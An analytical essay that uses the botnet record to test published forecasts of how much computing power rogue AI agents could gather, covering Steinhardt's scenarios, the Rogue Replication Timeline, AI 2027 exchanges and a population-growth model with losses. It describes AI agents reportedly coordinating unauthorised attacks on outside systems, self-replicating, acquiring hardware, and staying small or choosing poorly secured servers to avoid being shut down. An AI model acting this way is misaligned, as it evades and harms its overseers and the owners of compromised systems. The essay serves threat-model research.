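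The more work an agent gets from each host (c), the more likely the owner is to notice, so in the formula for usable compute, a higher c probably means more lost hosts, L(t). The longest-lasting botnets used very little of their hosts' processing power, so a forecast that combined their lifetimes with the full computing power of each machine would be too high.

### The botnets that stayed small

Johansmeyer's list includes only worms that affected a significant number of companies and that a public source blamed for more than $800 million of damage, so it can't be used to estimate how often worms fail. Halstead and Righetti doubt many of the damage figures, though they found separate evidence that many of the worms infected a large number of machines. Even among these worms, the number of infected systems ranges from about 21,000 for Mimail, a 2003 worm, to about 50 million for ILOVEYOU,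 an email worm from 2000, with a median of roughly a million.

Broader surveys found mostly small operations, both among the chat-channel botnets of the 2000s and among Monero-mining campaigns. Those surveys would have missed any malware that infected too few machines for researchers to notice. Nobody knows how many people have tried to build a botnet, so nobody can calculate what share succeeded.

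For a typical case, then, the famous figures are much too high. They are more relevant if there are many attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that one attempt in 200 produces a very large botnet. In that case, 200 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one. Attempts by copies of the same AI model would not be independent, however, because they would tend to fail for the same reasons.

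The record may also leave out some large botnets that nobody has discovered. MECOOL's infected television boxes, for instance, had been popular for years before Google acted against XCPE. Any such omissions offset some of the bias, but probably not much of it for ordinary botnets, since small ones are easier to overlook.

### Operators who had reasons not to grow

A botnet's size depends on what its operator wanted as well as what was possible. The attention Conficker drew may have scared its author away from using it. Halstead and Righetti describe a similar case, the worm EternalRocks, which appeared a month after the Shadow Brokers leak and used seven of the stolen NSA tools, compared with WannaCry's two. The developer of EternalRocks shut it down within weeks because of the press coverage.

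Criminals have good reasons to avoid attention. Russia rarely prosecutes its hackers, but it arrested members of the DarkSide group after their attack on an American fuel pipeline caused a diplomatic incident. Infecting more machines doesn't always earn criminals much more money, either. The payment addresses in WannaCry received only about $250,000, while North Korean hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in a single targeted attack.

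An agent that wanted as much computing power as possible would not stop growing for these reasons, so botnet sizes may be too low a guide to how much it could gather. The size of the gap depends on how strongly fear of the consequences restrains people, and Halstead and Righetti found little agreement about that in their survey. They asked how likely it was that at least one team of about ten experienced hackers would release a data-damaging worm within a year if it could. Their own estimate was 4 percent, the median expert's was 60 percent and the median superforecaster's was 90 percent. The question was about destruction rather than growth, but fear of arrest applies to both.

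Defenders could take away a rogue AI's machines, even though they could not send it to prison. They would probably respond to a known rogue AI at least as forcefully as they did to the Conficker botnet, so an AI that wanted to keep running might also prefer to stay small. This would depend largely on how much computing power it needed to achieve its goals.

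## What forecasts have been made of rogue AI compute, and what do they owe to botnets?

No published forecast uses the measured growth of botnets to estimate how much computing power a rogue AI could gather. The nearest attempt, from 2023, uses the peak sizes of past botnets but not their growth rates or lifespans. Other writers have predicted the number of rogue AIs, argued over what share of the world's AI chips such systems could hold, or estimated when capable enough agents will exist. Most mention botnets only as an illustration or not at all. Halstead and Righetti note that few published threat models explain how AI's hacking abilities would lead to any kind of harm, and their own survey asked about damage rather than computing power.

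### Steinhardt's thousands of copies

In 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published four short scenarios of AI catastrophe. They assume a future model with superhuman hacking skills. He called it GPT2030++, although his median date for such a system was 2035. He estimated a 3 to 20 percent chance that something like each scenario was possible.

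In one scenario, a user leaves the model collecting facts about physics for several weeks, and collecting information becomes its overriding aim. It then hacks into small data centres, or builds very large botnets, until it has enough graphics chips to run thousands of copies of itself. With 2,600 copies working at once, it can do 2,600 weeks of thinking, or 50 years, in a single week.

A footnote leads to an appendix with the calculation. Steinhardt assumed that the model needs at most 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations for each token, and that a person thinks at about four tokens a second. One copy working at human speed therefore needs:

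10¹⁴ × 4 = 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second

At that rate, 10¹⁸ operations per second would run 2,500 copies. The cloud company CoreWeave had at least 3,500 H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 30 percent of its chips would have been enough to run them. This half of the estimate is not based on botnets.

The other half does use botnet data. Steinhardt noted that many botnets had infected more than a million computers and some more than ten million. He also used the mining speed of the Smominru botnet and, for comparison, the total computing power of the volunteer project Folding@home. But engineers he consulted expected a large model to run about a thousand times less efficiently on a botnet of home computers, because most of the machines would be too small to hold one copy. With that penalty, 2,500 copies would need 10²¹ operations per second. The last two columns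 below divide Steinhardt's totals by his figure for one copy, first without the penalty and then with it.

| Basis of the estimate | Operations per second | Copies, no penalty | Copies, thousandfold penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million ordinary computers, using a tenth of each | 3 × 10¹⁵ | About 8 | Less than one |
| Smominru | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 75 | Less than one |
| Folding@home at its peak | 10¹⁸ | 2,500 | 2 or 3 |
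| 10 million computers in 2030, 30 percent of them with AI chips | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 225,000 | 225 |

Even the most generous botnet estimate is about eleven times too small to run thousands of copies of the AI. Steinhardt recognised this gap and suggested that a very capable AI might build a larger botnet than any so far, run smaller copies of itself or benefit from more efficient software. He considered data centres a more plausible source of computing power.

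The first and last rows have the same number of machines, but their computing power differs 30,000-fold. Nearly all of the result therefore comes from an assumption about the chips in future home computers rather than from the botnet record. The last row also drops the assumption that the botnet uses only a tenth of each machine. Keeping it would have reduced the 225 copies to about 22.

Steinhardt's estimate for Smominru has a different weakness. He compared the botnet's hash rate with that of a gaming graphics card, then assumed the botnet could do as much arithmetic as the number of cards needed to match its hash rate. But ordinary processors come much closer to graphics cards at mining Monero than at running AI models. Smominru consisted mostly of servers, so it could have matched well over a thousand cards at mining and still been much worse than those cards at AI work.

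Zhou and Freeman estimated in 2026 that Kimwolf's two million television boxes had about as much computing power as 40 H100s. That is roughly 67 times as much per device as in the first row of the table. That row assumes that only a tenth of each machine is used, which explains a factor of ten. The remaining factor of about seven shows how uncertain such conversions are, since a cheap television box is hardly a better computer than an ordinary PC.

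Steinhardt's appendix estimates only how large a botnet might be, not how long the AI would take to build one or how many machines it would lose in the meantime. A security researcher he consulted gave very wide margins of error for the size. The researcher cited Slammer, a worm that had infected many hosts very quickly, but thought computer security had generally improved since then.

### Starting from all the world's hardware

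Some writers start from the world's total computing hardware rather than the botnet record. AI Impacts' *What if you turned the world’s hardware into AI minds?* considers an AI that hacks the world's hardware, which it estimates at 200 exaflops or more (at least 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second). Steinhardt later put the total at about 10²², roughly 50 times higher. At the time of the earlier estimate, nobody knew how to turn hardware into general AI, so AI Impacts used the efficiency of the human brain as a reference point.

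An estimate of this kind gives only a very loose upper limit. By published estimates, the largest botnets on record, Conficker and BadBox 2.0, had roughly ten million machines each, a small fraction of the world's computers. Fiction has used similarly high figures. In the short story *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World*, an AI called Clippy compromises a billion devices, about 77 to 200 times the Rendon Group's estimates of Conficker's size.

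### A million rogue AIs by early 2027

The most specific published numbers come from *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025), by the forecasting blogger Alvin Ånestrand. It is an alternative version of the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, in which the fictional company OpenBrain develops increasingly capable agents. In Ånestrand's version, a developer publishes the weights of a sufficiently capable model in mid-2026, and people release copies, some carelessly and some on purpose. About 100,000 rogue instances are running by November 2026 and about a million by early 2027.

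Most of these AIs grow by earning money. People give them some starting funds and tell them to make more, and they spend most of their income on computing power. In November, 70 percent of the AIs only earn money, 20 percent work on cyberwarfare, 7 percent have miscellaneous goals and 3 percent have destructive ones. Governments shut down some of the most harmful, but the total keeps rising towards a saturation level, where bottlenecks make further growth difficult. A separate "Rogue AI Count Forecast" estimates that level.

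Botnet growth rates would be a poor check on this scenario, because an AI can rent a server whether or not it is vulnerable to attack. The scenario's growth is slow compared with that of worms. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so if it took four months, the population doubled roughly every five weeks. That is faster than BadBox grew, by either estimate of BadBox's doubling time, and far slower than Mirai grew.

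Many of the AIs in the scenario still follow the instructions people first gave them. Ånestrand calls them rogue because nobody can control them any longer, so an AI that a criminal could switch off would not belong in the total.

### The November 2026 figure and the public record

November 2026 has passed, so the first number can now be compared with events. The year brought serious incidents. In the best known, agents at OpenAI used a message board inside the company's systems to share weaknesses they had found and coordinate unauthorised attacks on outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, cite this as evidence that agents can develop and pursue harmful aims together. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) quotes a New York Times report of at least four more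 incidents, in which OpenAI's AI hacked or tried to break into government and university websites without being instructed to.

None of these was a population of AIs supporting itself on its own hardware. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes breaking into other systems and breaking out of containment from full escape. The first two had both happened by October 9. He still considered full escape hypothetical "but perhaps nearby".

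A case from late October looks more like the scenario. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, reports that a malicious agent was recruiting other AI agents for a cryptocurrency-mining operation. Like most of Ånestrand's rogue AIs, it was trying to make money. But a criminal may still have controlled it, and one operation falls far short of 100,000 independent instances.

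Judging by public reports, the forecast for November was therefore much too high. Undetected rogue AIs probably don't explain the difference, because in the scenario governments form teams to hunt them and the public briefly panics. The mechanism could still work later. The missing step seems to be an openly available model that can support itself for long periods, which the scenario may have expected too early.

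### What a million copies would need

The amount of computing power that a given number of rogue AIs would use depends on which model they run. In an online comment on his scenario, Ånestrand said he had at first expected larger effects, but then concluded that AIs based on Agent-2, one of OpenBrain's models, were too large for the rogue population to exceed "a few million instances at most".

In a separate exchange about the original *AI 2027*, one reader objected that Agent-2 seemed to need so much computing power that only a few servers could run it, and that their administrators would notice. The reply was that Agent-2 indeed could not run on personal computers, but that OpenBrain, with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power, could run something like a million copies at once, so one copy would need only about a ten-millionth of the world total. According to the reply, the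 number of servers that large was "probably 'a lot'", including some in universities and hobby projects. Agent-2 could try to take over all of them and sometimes get caught, or try only the least secure 0.1 percent and hope never to get caught.

By those figures, a million rogue copies of Agent-2 would use about as much computing power as OpenBrain, or 15 percent of the world's supply. All the AI chips in the world could run only six or seven million copies. In Ånestrand's scenario, Agent-2 replaces most of the earlier rogue AIs soon after its weights leak in early 2027, so his million instances imply a very large share of the world's hardware unless they run much more slowly than OpenBrain's copies. The limit of a few million does rule out larger numbers, but it is close to the physical maximum and does not show that rogue AIs could reach it.

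The reply about servers also has a technical problem. A data centre keeps one set of a model's parameters in memory and uses it for many copies at the same time. Dividing the total hardware by the number of copies can therefore give a figure far below what a single copy needs to run on its own, so a server that met this average could still be too small to hold the model.

Nobody in the exchange estimated how many suitable servers exist, so the 0.1 percent figure cannot be converted into an amount of computing power. The figure was used to make the point that an AI could be selective, and did not come from any record of how many servers attackers have taken.

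### Could rogue AIs hold 5 percent of the world's chips?

In an earlier forum debate, in 2024, participants disagreed about how hard it would be to cut off AI agents that could copy themselves and acquire resources. One thought that a world able to coordinate a major slowdown of AI development could also severely restrict rogue agents. This participant argued that the more work such agents did, the easier they would be to detect and shut down.

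Another replied that eliminating every rogue AI of roughly human ability might be very difficult, even with a concerted effort, because so many untracked chips are spread around the world. But they said they were not claiming that rogue AIs could get 5 percent or more of all graphics chips, or enough to compete with a well-resourced company. On this view, the world could keep rogue AIs from getting most of the supply, and their position would get worse as manufacturers handled newer chips more carefully.

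Both positions include a limit on size and differ mainly on whether the last few could survive. The limit is plausible because five companies own most of the world's AI computing power, by Epoch AI's estimate, and have strong reasons to guard it.

The 5 percent threshold is also so high that an AI could fall well short of it and still have much more computing power than any known botnet. In January 2026, 5 percent would have meant at least 750,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 19,000 times the estimate for Kimwolf.

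One participant in the debate supposed that a future model might take up 5 terabytes even after quantisation, too much for a server with eight H100s, and estimated that 8 to 12 such servers could hold it. The first copy would therefore need 64 to 96 chips, although the same chips could then run more copies at the same time. If the models that matter are that large, a rogue AI cannot build up its computing power one small machine at a time, as botnets do.

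### A date without an amount

A 2026 report on highly autonomous cyber-capable agents discusses when they might arrive. It defines them as AI systems that could plan and carry out attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without human oversight. The researchers compare the first serious release of such an agent with the Morris worm of 1988, which infected about 10 percent of the computers then connected to the internet within 24 hours. They expect an agent to be worse than the worm because it could coordinate many copies of itself and gather resources over time.

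The researchers use the comparison only as an illustration. They do not apply the 10 percent figure to today's internet, which would be unreasonable because computers in 1988 were open by default and had few security measures.

Their rough date of 2028 to 2030 comes from tests of AI models. The tests measure a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, judged by how long the task takes a human expert. The researchers chose a target of one month of work, or about 192 hours, and asked how many doublings separate current models from it:

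doublings needed = log₂(192 ÷ current time horizon in hours)

On software tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a horizon of 6 hours and 34 minutes in December 2025. The target is 4.9 doublings away, which at seven months each means late 2028. On hacking tasks, the UK AI Security Institute measured a horizon of 1 hour and 20 minutes around mid-2025. From there the target is 7.2 doublings away, which at eight months each means the second quarter of 2030.

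The result depends heavily on how much work a campaign is assumed to need. If it needs six months of work instead of one, the range moves to between mid-2030 and early 2032. The forecast also uses a standard of 50 percent reliability, which may be too low for an attack with only one chance, though an attacker who can easily try again may not need more. At 80 percent reliability, GPT-5.2's horizon was 55 minutes. Starting from there would delay the software date by about 20 months if that horizon doubled at the same pace.

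The researchers call the dates a suggestive sketch, and their main assumption is that progress continues at its past rate. The OpenAI agents' attacks on outside systems in 2026 suggest that parts of the ability arrived earlier, although these were not month-long campaigns against well-defended networks. The researchers also thought that loss of control was unlikely with the earliest versions of such agents, so the date when agents become feasible does not predict when a rogue population would appear. They did not estimate how much computing power such a population might gather.

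### A growth equation with losses

Crawley and Tanaka's paper, from October 2026, is a mathematical model of how a population of AI agents might grow. They say plainly that it is not meant to make precise predictions. But it includes losses from the start, which the other estimates mostly leave out. Their equation is:

τ × dN/dt = N × [κ × p(N) − μ]

N is the number of active AI systems, and τ is the average time they take to make one joint attempt to add more. The attempt succeeds with probability p(N). A success adds κ new systems for each existing one, while the population loses a fraction μ of its members in the same period. The population grows only if p(N) is greater than μ/κ.

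In the logistic equation, which describes how worms spread, growth per host is highest at the beginning, but in Crawley and Tanaka's model, growth per agent is lowest then, because a larger group can pool its work and is more likely to succeed. The population can therefore have a critical size, below which it dies out and above which it grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

To link success to effort, Crawley and Tanaka treat each attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions:

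p(C) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (C/C_ref)^(−ρ/ln B)

Here C is the useful work the group does, and p_ref is the chance of success at a reference amount of work, C_ref. B is the number of branches at each step, and ρ describes how much a deeper search helps. Each doubling of the work reduces the chance of failure by the same proportion, so the gains shrink as success becomes likely.

To illustrate the threshold with invented numbers, suppose that a success adds half a system per member, 10 percent of members disappear in each period, and the exponent ρ/ln B is 0.2. The group then needs a 20 percent chance of success to hold its size. If 100 agents have a 10 percent chance and useful work rises in proportion to their number, the critical size is about 180. If losses double to 20 percent, the critical size rises to about 760. A moderate change in how quickly defenders remove agents could therefore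 decide whether a group grows or dies out.

This matters for using botnets as an anchor. If collaboration is as important as the model assumes, the early growth of a small rogue population would be a poor guide to the growth of a large one, and might make the danger look smaller than it is. Early growth could also make the danger look larger than it is, because larger populations may be easier to detect, as one side argued in the 2024 debate. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that their constant loss rate ignores this.

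The model also assumes that computing power and other resources never run short. Growth above the threshold therefore has no ceiling, but every measured worm and botnet eventually reached one.

The paper takes concepts from botnets but no measurements. It cites cryptojacking as a precedent for agents that use stolen hardware to run more agents. It also mentions a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of agents could take over internet infrastructure through persistent botnets, but it doesn't give a size for those botnets. Its definition of a population member draws on botnet research that distinguishes a compromised machine from one connected to the operator's system. The paper counts an infected machine only if it adds an active AI system that can help the population grow.

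### Growth, conversion and losses

The botnet record suggests that forecasts can go wrong by extending early growth too far, treating a count of machines as computing power, or leaving out losses. The table shows whether each estimate has these problems.

| Estimate | Use of botnet data | Early growth extended too far? | Machines treated as computing power? | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, 2023 | Peak sizes and one hash rate | No growth rate used | No, but the conversion is very uncertain | Left out |
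| Forum debate, 2024 | None | No growth rate used | No, it concerns shares of chips | Discussed, without a rate |
| *Rogue Replication Timeline*, 2025 | None in the growth it describes | Growth levels off | Counts AIs, without an amount of computing power | Described, without a rate |
| *AI 2027* exchange | None | No growth rate used | Average cost of a copy treated as the minimum | Detection mentioned, without a rate |
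| Report on cyber-capable agents, 2026 | Morris worm as an illustration | Extends AI progress, not botnet growth | No amount given | Not part of the date |
| Zhou and Freeman, 2026 | Size of Kimwolf | Not in the Kimwolf estimate | No, it converts them to H100s | Not in the Kimwolf estimate |
| Crawley and Tanaka, 2026 | Definition and precedent | No ceiling above the threshold | No, it counts active AI systems | Included at a constant rate |

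Few of these forecasts make the error that made the Mirai extrapolation 730 times too high, mainly because hardly any used a measured growth rate. Extending Ånestrand's numbers would repeat the error. Another eight months at the same pace would turn one million rogue AIs into 100 million, which is about 15 times the number of Agent-2 copies that all the world's AI chips could run, based on the figures in the *AI 2027* exchange.

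Forecasts more often leave out losses, but how much this matters depends on the forecast. A population that loses 4 percent of its members a month, as Conficker did in the median country, would have to add about 0.8 members a month for each existing one to grow tenfold in four months. At Mirai's loss rate of 45 percent a month, it would have to add about 1.2. Losses on that scale would make such growth harder but would not rule it out.

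Steinhardt's AI needs its copies for only a week, during which a botnet shrinking at Mirai's rate would lose about 13 percent of its machines. Mozi's infections lasted about two days on average. With infections that short, the AI would have to replace its machines three or four times within the week, and each replacement would need its part of the model before it could do any work.
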